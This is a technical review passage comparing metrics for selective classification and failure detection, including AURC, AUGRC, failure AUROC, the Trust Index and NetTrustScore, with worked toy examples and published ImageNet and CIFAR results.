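| Error rate | AURC, perfect ranking | AURC, random scores | Excess AURC, random scores | Excess AURC, half-sorted | Normalised AURC, half-sorted |
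|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.094 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.136 | 0.54 |

When the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the half-sorted ranking's excess AURC almost triples, but its normalised AURC rises by only 0.03.

Cattelan and Silva normalise AURC instead of switching to failure AUROC because they tune confidence scores on a fixed classifier to minimise AURC. For a fixed classifier, normalised AURC always ranks confidence scores in the same order as AURC, whereas failure AUROC may not.

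### Errors that are easy to detect

Failure AUROC can mislead when the choice of confidence score changes the classifier. Some scores need an extra training objective, and with Monte Carlo dropout, the average over many runs may select a different class from a single run. Each method is then scored on its own set of errors. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that lowers accuracy can raise its failure AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. In their illustration, three methods give identical confidence scores to pictures of apes and bears, and the method that causes extra errors gets the highest failure AUROC.

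Classifier P shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new training method makes P's answers at positions 9 and 10 wrong but leaves its other answers and all its confidence scores unchanged.

| Measure | P | P with two more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Failure AUROC | 22% | 76% |
| AURC | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| Excess AURC | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Normalised AURC | 1.48 | 0.46 |

This change helps no user. Up to 80% coverage, the system accepts the same predictions as before and makes the same error at position 3. At higher coverage, it makes more errors. AURC therefore gets worse, but failure AUROC, excess AURC and normalised AURC all improve. Excess and normalised AURC improve because they compare the classifier with the best possible AURC, which rises when accuracy falls and so sets a lower standard.

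Average precision, another ranking measure, can be distorted in the same way when researchers treat errors as the class to detect. Jaeger and colleagues note that it is typically highest at the start of training, when the network still makes many errors.

Galil and colleagues defend failure AUROC against a similar objection from Ding and colleagues, who changed a network's least confident right answers to wrong ones and left the confidence scores unchanged. Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's scores would change along with its answers. They add that continuing the procedure until the ranking is perfect produces a useful classifier, because its user knows exactly which answers to trust. They also report that the network with the highest failure AUROC among their 523 had the fourth-highest accuracy, so a high value need not come from extra errors.

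The second reply is weaker than it looks, because giving P a perfect ranking this way would require making all its answers from position 4 to position 10 wrong. A user could then accept the first two predictions without error, but the original P already allowed that. The first reply and the evidence from the 523 networks are stronger, though they concern comparing finished networks using the MSP. Jaeger and colleagues are concerned with methods that change training to produce a confidence score, which could reduce accuracy.

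### How much a confident error should count

Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert had recommended AURC, but they later worked with Traub and others on *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, which argues that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors.

An error at position $j$ raises the selective risk at every coverage from that position onwards. When the system has accepted $k$ predictions, the error adds $1/k$ to the selective risk, so its total contribution to AURC is

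$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

An error near the top of the ranking adds large terms, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/3, that an error further down does not. In a large test set, an error's terms add up to about $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of predictions ranked at or above it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as an average loss with these logarithmic weights. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also treats AURC as a weighted average, and uses this form to study how well a finite test set estimates AURC. The estimates converge at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ for $n$ examples, slightly slower than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of an ordinary average.

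Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which counts silent failures as a share of all inputs:

$$\text{generalised risk}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\geq t]$$

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues that selective risk measures the chance of error for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. Assessing the whole system requires the risk of a silent failure, meaning a wrong prediction that the system accepts, for any patient before that decision is made. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this second risk over all coverages. Each error among $N$ predictions adds $1/N$ at every coverage that includes it, so its weight falls linearly as $1-u$, where $u$ is the fraction of predictions ranked as more confident.

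| Share of predictions ranked at or above the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC and AUGRC give almost the same weight to errors near the bottom of the confidence ranking, but AURC gives far more weight to errors near the top. In a test set of 9,000 images, AURC weights an error in the most confident prediction about 14 times as heavily as an error in the middle of the ranking, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

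At any single coverage, selective risk and generalised risk put classifiers in the same order, because generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. The order can differ only when the risks are averaged over coverages. The following rankings of ten predictions show how far the averages can diverge.

| Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
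| 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The first two rankings have the same accuracy and the same failure AUROC, but the first has twice the AURC because of its error at position 1. The third ranking has lower accuracy and lower failure AUROC than the first but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 predictions.

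They set five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

- Task alignment: the score depends on both accuracy and ranking quality.
- Monotonicity: if one of the two improves and the other stays the same, the score improves.
- Ranking interpretability: the score measures ranking quality by the distance from the best possible order, as failure AUROC does by counting pairs.
- Flexibility in the confidence score: the score works with any confidence score, including one computed outside the classifier.
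- Flexibility in the error: the score works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

By their assessment, AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability, and excess and normalised AURC have the same two faults. Failure AUROC does not depend on accuracy and works only with errors scored as simply right or wrong. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood fail on monotonicity because they also measure calibration, and they work only with the classifier's own probabilities. AUGRC meets all five criteria.

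AURC's heavier weights on high-confidence errors are still defensible. A user who accepts only the most confident tenth of predictions would be badly hurt by an error among them, and AURC weights that coverage level as much as any other. The objection to AURC is strongest when nobody plans to use the classifier at such low coverage.

### AUGRC as a combination of accuracy and AUROC

*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) gives a formula for AUGRC that is easy to apply by hand. If $r_i$ is the position of prediction $i$ in the ranking, then

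$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\left(N - r_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

P's error at position 3 contributes 7.5, so its AUGRC is 7.5/100 = 0.075. Q's errors contribute 1.5 and 0.5, so its AUGRC is 0.020. The version of P with two more errors scores 0.095, so AUGRC, like AURC, correctly gets worse.

For right-or-wrong errors, Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC:

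$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The first term is the penalty for ranking correct predictions below wrong ones, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. AUGRC is also half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and random confidence scores give $(1-\text{acc})/2$.

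The identity puts a price on accuracy in terms of ranking. Take one classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80, and another with 85% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.95:

$$0.20 \times 0.90 \times 0.10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10)^2 = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023$$

$$0.05 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15)^2 = 0.0064 + 0.0113 \approx 0.018$$

The less accurate classifier has the better AUGRC, at 0.018. Its AUGRC would still be better as long as its failure AUROC stayed above about 0.91. The more accurate classifier would need a failure AUROC of 0.86 to reach the same AUGRC of 0.018.

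The relative weight of accuracy and ranking in AUGRC depends on how accurate the classifier already is. Around 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80, one more point of accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as three more points of failure AUROC. Around 98% accuracy, it improves AUGRC about as much as eleven more points. For very accurate classifiers, therefore, AUGRC responds mostly to accuracy. Model B, the stock predictor with 40% accuracy and a perfect ranking, also still scores worse than model A, which is 95% accurate but cannot rank its predictions at all. B's AUGRC is 0.18 and A's is 0.025, where lower is better.

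The identity also means that when two confidence scores apply to the same predictions, AUGRC and failure AUROC must rank them in the same order, because accuracy is equal. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis and related tasks, confirmed the identity on its own data to within 0.00001, so it did not use AUGRC as an independent check on failure AUROC. AUGRC adds information only when accuracies differ or when errors vary in severity.

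### Does the choice change which method wins?

Traub and colleagues tested whether replacing AURC with AUGRC matters in practice. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using the networks and settings from Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. To allow for chance, they resampled each test set 500 times and averaged each score's rank across the samples. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three places in the ranking on five of the six datasets. In statistical tests, the ranking was stable under each measure separately, which suggests that most of the changes come from the measures and not from noise.

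The size of the effect is harder to judge. Without resampling the test sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on only three datasets, which were BREEDS (ImageNet pictures in 13 broad categories), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). Part of the change also comes from tuning. On BREEDS, a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network with an extra output for abstaining, ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC when Traub and colleagues chose the network's settings separately for each measure. With the same settings for both, it ranked first by AURC and second by AUGRC.

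A comparison by Traub and colleagues on CIFAR-10 shows where the disagreement comes from. The two confidence scores they compared came with slightly different classifiers. One was the DeepGamblers abstention output, and the other was the entropy of the average prediction over many Monte Carlo dropout runs, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking quality, but its AURC was worse. Its AUGRC was better, at 0.0044 against 0.0047. With the same settings for both measures, DeepGamblers ranked eighth of the 13 scores by AURC and third by AUGRC.

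DeepGamblers made 446 errors on the test set, but its four most confident errors caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to about 27% coverage. When Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods, they found ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. If the label is wrong, the network's confident prediction may have been correct, yet AURC penalises it most heavily. A developer who compares AURCs should therefore inspect the few most confident errors first. AUGRC reduces the influence of such pictures but does not remove it.

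By November 2026, researchers had not settled on one score. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* uses AUGRC as its primary outcome. *ShiftGuard*, from the same month, uses AURC, along with failure AUROC and selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage.

### Coverage at a required accuracy

A user with a fixed safety limit may have no need for an average over all thresholds. Galil and colleagues measure the largest coverage at which the accepted predictions reach a required accuracy $a$:

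$$\text{coverage at accuracy } a = \max_t\,\{\text{coverage}(t) : \text{selective risk}(t) \leq 1-a\}$$

For P and Q, the winner depends on the requirement.

| Required accuracy | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 88% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

At 95%, P can keep only its first two predictions, while Q can keep eight. At 90%, P can keep everything.

This measure can reveal a weakness that AURC does not show. Galil and colleagues compared two ImageNet networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet had better overall accuracy and AURC, but it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

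Its drawback is that it describes only one point on the curve. A classifier that just misses the requirement may score far worse than one that just meets it, and a different requirement may reverse their order. Choosing the threshold on the test data also makes the result look better than it will be in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies rejection to the identification of molecules, chooses the threshold with a statistical guarantee and then checks the actual risk on separate data. It reports coverage for a range of target risks, alongside AURC.

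If the user knows only the range in which the required coverage will fall, Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk over that range. Averaging over the full curve can lead to the wrong choice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rejection rule that does well at 50% to 70% coverage and badly at 80%. The rule has a good area under the risk-coverage curve, but it would be a poor choice for a user who needs 80% coverage.

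As researchers usually compute them, all of these measures treat every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in usefulness, because one ranks its more harmful errors higher. The less useful system can even have the better AURC. The same is true of any measure computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers, including failure AUROC and the usual form of AUGRC. If some errors are more harmful than others, users need a measure that takes the difference into account.

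### Two scores and two thresholds

A classifier may also receive foreign inputs, which belong to none of its classes, and a score that ranks errors well on familiar inputs may detect foreign ones poorly. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates systems that use two scores. One estimates whether the input resembles the training data, and the other estimates whether the predicted class is right. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Coverage is the share of familiar inputs the system accepts, and every accepted foreign input counts as an error.

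They propose two measures, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. It is the highest value of this combination over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC extends AURC. Several pairs of thresholds can produce the same coverage $u$, and DS-AURC uses the one with the lowest selective risk:

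$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,:\,\text{coverage}=u} \text{selective risk}(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,du$$

DS-AURC can never be higher than the AURC of either score alone, because the available threshold pairs include those with one threshold set so low that it rejects nothing. This is true by definition, even if the second score is useless. Finding the minimum over these pairs also requires knowing the right answers, so Li and colleagues describe DS-AURC as an optimistic bound.

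Their experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on a mixture of familiar and foreign images. Adding a second score helped more when the foreign images were very different from the training data, such as digits and textures. For those images, the AURC of the MSP alone was 0.368, and the best second score reduced this to a DS-AURC of 0.313. When the foreign images were similar to the training data, the improvement was only from 0.203 to 0.196.

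The joint measures can also rank two methods when the separate measures give conflicting results. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix gave slightly higher accuracy and better detection of foreign digits, but a worse AURC on familiar images. Ordinary training was better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

In a further test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 pictures as the foreign images, and then applied them to a test set with handwritten digits. The two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for each score alone. The second score helped under these realistic conditions, but only by about one point over the better single score. The best thresholds for the test set would have given 31.9%. This is the DS-F1 figure, and it is about six points higher than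 a user would have achieved.

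## The Trust Index as a companion to accuracy

Ao and colleagues define the Trust Index (TI) as the accuracy on the predictions that remain after the system rejects as many predictions as the classifier gets wrong. The coverage, or share of predictions kept, therefore equals the classifier's accuracy. This avoids both choosing a coverage by hand and averaging over coverages that no user wants. They propose reporting the TI beside ordinary accuracy because the more accurate of two classifiers can have the lower TI.

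### The optimal point

Organisations choose how many inputs their classifiers reject, so, as Ao and colleagues point out, there is no common coverage at which to compare classifiers of different accuracies. They instead compare each classifier at the coverage equal to its accuracy, which they call the optimal point, a term from the 2018 work that introduced excess AURC. If a classifier that is right on 84% of inputs ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it would make no errors up to 84% coverage, and reducing coverage further would only reject right answers.

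To compute TI, sort the test predictions from most to least confident and count the right ones. If there are $K$ right predictions, keep the $K$ most confident predictions and find the share of them that are right:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(1 - f_{(j)}\bigr)$$

As before, $f_{(j)}$ is 1 if the prediction at position $j$ is wrong. Classifier P is correct nine times out of ten, so $K = 9$. Its nine most confident predictions include the error at position 3, which gives a TI of 8/9, or 0.889. Q is correct eight times, and its eight most confident predictions are all correct, so its TI is 1. Q therefore has the higher TI even though P is more accurate.

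The two values correspond to different coverages, 90% for P and 80% for Q, and the two classifiers tie at 90%. A user who has fixed the coverage should therefore compare accuracies at that coverage rather than TIs.

### The partial area

Ao and colleagues also propose a score for the part of the risk-coverage curve between the optimal point and full coverage. They call it the excess area under the optimal risk-coverage curve (E-AUoptRC). It is the area between the classifier's curve and the curve of a perfect ranking. For a classifier with accuracy $a$,

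$$\text{E-AUoptRC} = \int_{a}^{1}\left[\text{selective risk}(c) - \left(1-\frac{a}{c}\right)\right]dc$$

The gap between the curves is $1 - \text{TI}$ at the optimal point and zero at full coverage. The partial area is therefore roughly a triangle with height $1-\text{TI}$ and width $1-a$, which is why Ao and colleagues treat TI as an easier substitute for the area. Q's partial area is zero and P's is about 0.005.

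The width of that triangle is the error rate, so the partial area depends strongly on accuracy. Random confidence scores give a partial area of 0.005 at a 10% error rate and 0.040 at 30%, an eightfold increase. Excess AURC, which has the same fault, increases less than threefold over that range. The partial area and TI can also rank models differently. On ImageNet, EfficientNet had a slightly better partial area than DenseNet121 (0.0148 against 0.0151) but a worse TI (0.847 against 0.856).

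### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Ao and colleagues computed TI for seven networks on ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they downloaded pretrained networks and tested them on 25,000 images. Four of the seven were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

Swin, a transformer, had the highest accuracy, 84.39%, but its TI of 0.901 was lower than the 0.906 of ViT, an earlier transformer with an accuracy of 83.26%. ConvNext, which is not a transformer, had the same TI as ViT and an accuracy of 83.46%. On CIFAR-100, VGG13 was more accurate than the deeper VGG19, at 74.31% against 73.69%, but had a lower TI, at 0.873 against 0.886. VGG13 had the better AURC, at 0.075 against 0.083. Ao and colleagues conclude that the highest accuracy does not guarantee the highest TI, and that TI is therefore necessary for judging trustworthiness.

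The paper gives Swin a TI of 0.92 in a worked example, where the selective risk at the optimal point is about 0.08, but a TI of 0.901 in the results table. The value in the table is probably right, because it fits the reported partial areas better. For the other ten networks, the partial area is between 75% and 82% of the triangle described above. Swin's is 84% of the triangle if its TI is 0.901 and 105% if its TI is 0.92. If 0.92 were correct, Swin would have the highest TI and rank first on both measures.

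### What TI measures

At TI's optimal point, the failure detector rejects as many predictions as the classifier gets wrong. The number of wrong predictions it accepts (silent failures) therefore equals the number of correct predictions it rejects (wasted reviews). For example, if it accepts ten wrong predictions, it must have rejected ten correct ones.

TI is therefore both the share of accepted predictions that are right (precision) and the share of right predictions that the system accepts (recall). The point where precision and recall are equal is called the break-even point, and researchers in information retrieval have long used it. If 20 documents in a collection are relevant to a query, R-precision is the share of a search engine's top 20 results that are relevant. The Stanford NLP Group explains in its online guide to information retrieval that this measure is identical to the break-even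 point. TI is R-precision with right predictions in place of relevant documents.

The parallel also suggests that one point can represent a whole curve. *A Geometric Interpretation of R-precision* shows that R-precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, under assumptions it describes as very reasonable. On real search data, the difference between R-precision and average precision, another estimate of that area, depended largely on how well those assumptions held. By analogy, TI should be a fair summary of a ranking with an ordinary shape, but a poor one if the ranking behaves unusually at one end.

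The share of errors that the system catches also follows from TI. Silent failures make up $(1-\text{TI})\,a$ of all inputs, and errors make up $1-a$, so

$$\text{share of errors caught} = 1 - (1-\text{TI})\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the ranking is random, the accepted predictions are no better than the rest, and TI equals the accuracy on average. A chance-corrected TI sets that value to 0 and a perfect ranking to 1:

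$$\text{chance-corrected TI} = \frac{\text{TI}-a}{1-a}$$

Applying the same correction to the share of errors caught gives the same number. Ao and colleagues report neither quantity, so the last two columns of the table are calculated from their published accuracies and TIs.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | TI | Errors caught (calculated) | Chance-corrected TI (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
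| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 71.84% | 0.856 | 63% | 0.49 |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | 75.57% | 0.847 | 53% | 0.37 |
| CrossViT | ImageNet | 81.93% | 0.894 | 52% | 0.41 |
| CaiT | ImageNet | 82.99% | 0.903 | 53% | 0.43 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 83.26% | 0.906 | 53% | 0.44 |
| ConvNext | ImageNet | 83.46% | 0.906 | 53% | 0.43 |
| Swin | ImageNet | 84.39% | 0.901 | 46% | 0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 70.75% | 0.851 | 64% | 0.49 |
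| ResNet56 | CIFAR-100 | 72.23% | 0.857 | 63% | 0.49 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 73.69% | 0.886 | 68% | 0.57 |
| VGG13 | CIFAR-100 | 74.31% | 0.873 | 63% | 0.51 |

### How heavily TI rewards accuracy

DenseNet121 catches a larger share of its errors than any other ImageNet network in the table, but its TI is the second lowest because it makes so many errors. At its optimal point, silent failures make up 10% of all inputs, compared with 8% for ViT, and DenseNet121 also rejects more inputs. A user would be right to prefer ViT, but a reader who takes TI as a measure of how well a network detects its own errors will wrongly conclude that ViT does this better than DenseNet121.

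Accuracy also limits how low TI can go. Even if the system accepts every error, a classifier with accuracy $a$ of at least 50% still has a TI of $(2a-1)/a$. At 90% accuracy this minimum is 0.889, which is P's score because the system accepts P's only error. At 99% accuracy it is 0.990, higher than the TI of any network in the table. DenseNet121 would have to catch 97% of its errors to match a classifier with 99% accuracy that catches none.

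Replacing TI with its chance-corrected version would create a different problem, because the corrected value can rise when a classifier makes more errors. One case in the comparison of ranking scores gives P two more errors, at positions 9 and 10. TI falls from 0.889 to 0.857, as it should, but the chance-corrected value rises from −0.11 to 0.52.

TI can also rise when a classifier makes more errors. Suppose ten predictions have errors at positions 8 and 9. The accuracy is 80%, the top eight predictions include one error, and TI is 0.875. If the prediction at position 10 is also wrong, accuracy falls to 70%, the system keeps only the top seven, and TI rises to 1. The extra error moves the optimal point from 8 to 7, which excludes the silent failure at position 8. Reports of TI should include accuracy, as Ao and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see when one improves while the other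 worsens.

### Perfect calibration and perfect ranking

A perfectly calibrated model can still make errors at the optimal point, contrary to the justification Ao and colleagues give for it, because a calibrated score may not rank predictions at all. Model A, the stock predictor, gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Its TI is 0.95 on average, the same as its accuracy, but the exact value depends on how the program orders tied scores. Jaeger and colleagues found the same source of noise in AURC programs. Model B has a TI of 1 despite an ECE of 40%.

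Reaching zero errors at the optimal point requires a perfect ranking, which overlapping classes can make impossible. The perfectly calibrated ideal classifier from the earlier example is right on 95% of the easier half of inputs and 70% of the harder half, or 82.5% overall. At 82.5% coverage, it accepts all the easier inputs and 65% of the harder ones, for a TI of 0.85, and catches only 30% of its errors. Rabanser and Papernot state that their perfect-ordering bound assumes the data contain no unavoidable errors. Their gap at the optimal point is $1-\text{TI}$, so a low TI can reflect noisy labels or a weak model as well as poor ranking.

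A second experiment by Ao and colleagues also weakens the link between TI and calibration. They compared five ways of training ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet. Margin-based label smoothing gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 1.87% against 3.76% for ordinary training. On the predictions accepted at the optimal point, the ECE was 0.92% against 4.25%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 64.74% against 64.82%. TI was slightly lower, at 0.817 against 0.821, although it should have been clearly higher if TI combined accuracy with calibration, as Ao and colleagues describe it.

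The "optimal" point is also not necessarily the best threshold for a real ranking. Under Chow's rule, the best threshold depends on the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. A hospital where missing a tumour is far worse than doing a second reading should reject more predictions than the classifier gets wrong. TI can supply a common point for comparing classifiers, but Ao and colleagues also suggest it as a reference for choosing a threshold, and it doesn't account for these penalties.

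### The size of the gaps

Ao and colleagues report one TI value per network, without error bars. Their main examples rest on small differences, 0.005 between ViT and Swin and 0.013 between VGG19 and VGG13.

On ImageNet, the system accepts about 21,000 of the 25,000 test images at the optimal point, which gives each TI a standard error of roughly 0.002. If the two networks made errors independently, the standard error of the difference would be just under 0.003, and the gap of 0.005 would be less than two standard errors. But both networks classified the same images, so their errors overlap and the true uncertainty is probably smaller. A paired test on the individual predictions would show whether the gap is statistically significant.

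Part of the gap also comes from comparing the two networks at different coverages. Because Swin is more accurate, it must accept about one more input in a hundred than ViT. If 30% of Swin's predictions just above its threshold are wrong, lowering its coverage to ViT's 83.26% would raise its accuracy on accepted predictions from 0.901 to about 0.904 and halve the gap.

The CIFAR-100 comparison uses fewer images. Ao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which is 6,000 images if they divided the whole collection. With that many images, the gap of 0.013 is again about two standard errors, assuming independence. The accuracy difference of 0.62 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.8, so VGG13 may not be the more accurate network.

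The example of P and Q proves that TI and accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. The published results suggest that this also happens with real networks, but they don't establish how often or whether the reversals are large enough to matter.

### What TI leaves out at low coverage

Ao and colleagues chose one coverage near the top of the range because, they argue, few applications can discard more than half of their data, so performance at very low coverage matters little. They add that a perfect model makes no errors below the optimal point, so the comparison should concentrate on the region where errors occur.

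The argument about discarded data supports ignoring coverages below 50%, but not those between 50% and Swin's optimal point of 84%, where many systems could operate. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, had to reduce coverage to just under 60% to guarantee a 2% error on ImageNet. Real networks also make errors at coverages below the optimal point; otherwise their TI would be 1.

These errors account for most of the excess AURC. Subtracting the partial area leaves the area below the optimal point, which is 84% of the excess for Swin and 75% for ViT. Dividing that area by the width of the region gives an average selective risk of 4.1% for Swin and 2.3% for ViT. The networks therefore differ much more in the part of the curve that TI omits. A few very confident errors could cause much of this difference, but a user with a strict error limit would want to know about them.

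Whether label smoothing appears better than ordinary training depends on the coverage region being measured. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, it had a higher TI (0.824 against 0.821) but a worse AURC (0.132 against 0.129). Ao and colleagues take this as evidence for TI, because label smoothing had the lowest risk at coverages from 65% to 100%, where they expect a system to operate. But with around 10,000 test images, the 0.003 difference in TI is less than half a standard error, and it disappears after correction for chance, which gives both methods 0.49. Label smoothing's accuracy was 0.64 points higher, which alone explains its higher TI. The higher TI is therefore not evidence against AURC, which also covers the strict error limits where label smoothing does the most harm.

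### The trust score

TI is easy to confuse with the trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018. The trust score measures confidence in a single prediction, whereas TI evaluates a classifier over a whole test set.

To compute the trust score, Jiang and colleagues take the training examples of each class and discard those in sparsely populated regions, which may be outliers. They then measure two distances from the new input, one to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and one to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The score is

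$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

If a photograph is at distance 3 from the nearest cat and distance 6 from the nearest fox, the answer "cat" scores 2 and the answer "fox" scores 0.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the one the classifier chose. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier's answer agrees with that of the best possible classifier. A high score does not mean the answer is right in cases where even the best possible classifier often errs.

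Jiang and colleagues tuned the trust score to detect errors at a cutoff that corresponds to the classifier's accuracy, so they used the idea behind TI's operating point five years before TI. The trust score ranked predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on low- and medium-dimensional data. On one digit dataset, its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets it brought little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Because the trust score is a confidence score, a developer could sort predictions by it and compute TI from that order.

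*A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) adapts the trust score to check predictions while a system is running. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes GradTrust, a different score for single predictions. It was among the two best methods on 13 of 14 ImageNet networks and outperformed softmax confidence on all of them. A better confidence score raises a classifier's TI without changing its accuracy.

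### NetTrustScore

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, had already proposed a single number for the trustworthiness of a whole network. They criticise the trust score for its many distance calculations and for giving no overall assessment of the classifier. Their starting point is that people lose trust in someone who is confident and wrong, or hesitant and right. For a prediction with confidence $C$, they define

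$$\text{question-answer trust} = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the prediction is right} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The exponents let a user change the reward for justified confidence and the penalty for unjustified confidence. Wong and colleagues set both to 1. They average the result within each class and then over the classes to get the NetTrustScore.

NetTrustScore uses the size of the confidence, while TI uses only its order. The four scores from the earlier comparison of calibration and ranking, all for a classifier with 90% accuracy, illustrate the difference. The values are for the case where the two levels of confidence are the same in every class and every class has the same accuracy.

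| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | TI | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The third score perfectly separates correct from incorrect predictions but gets the lowest NetTrustScore. The fourth ranks every error above every correct prediction and gets 0.81.

With both exponents at 1, NetTrustScore also rewards exaggerated confidence. A prediction that is correct with probability $p$ scores $pC + (1-p)(1-C)$ on average, which increases with $C$ whenever $p$ is above one half. The classifier in the first row would raise its NetTrustScore from 0.82 to 0.90 by reporting a confidence of 1 on every input, even though its errors would be just as hard to find and its calibration would be worse.

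Wong and colleagues tested four networks on 2,500 ImageNet pictures. NetTrustScore put them in the same order as accuracy:

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

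ResNet-50 was the most confident when wrong and had the smallest difference between its two mean confidences, but its accuracy gave it the highest NetTrustScore. Wong and colleagues note that its overconfidence narrowed its lead. In this test, a buyer would have picked the same network by NetTrustScore as by accuracy.

Other researchers have still used NetTrustScore. *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022) uses it to compare a new network with existing ones. *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2022) averages question-answer trust over the positive cases in its test data. *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (2022) chooses NetTrustScore because its equations are simple, it is easy to interpret and it can be calculated quickly from the confidence alone. TI has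 the same three advantages and, unlike NetTrustScore, cannot be raised by inflating every confidence.

### Later use of TI and later proposals

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, used TI to compare confidence scores for a language model that classifies sentences as simple or complex. Because one class was more common than the other, they replaced accuracy with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall within each class and weights the classes equally. The system therefore rejects a share of inputs equal to one minus the macro-F1. This generally differs from the share of errors, so silent failures and wasted reviews are no longer equal in number. Khallaf and Sharoff also measure the partial area up to the optimal point, whereas Ao and colleagues measure it from that point to full coverage, so E-AUoptRC values from the two papers are not comparable.

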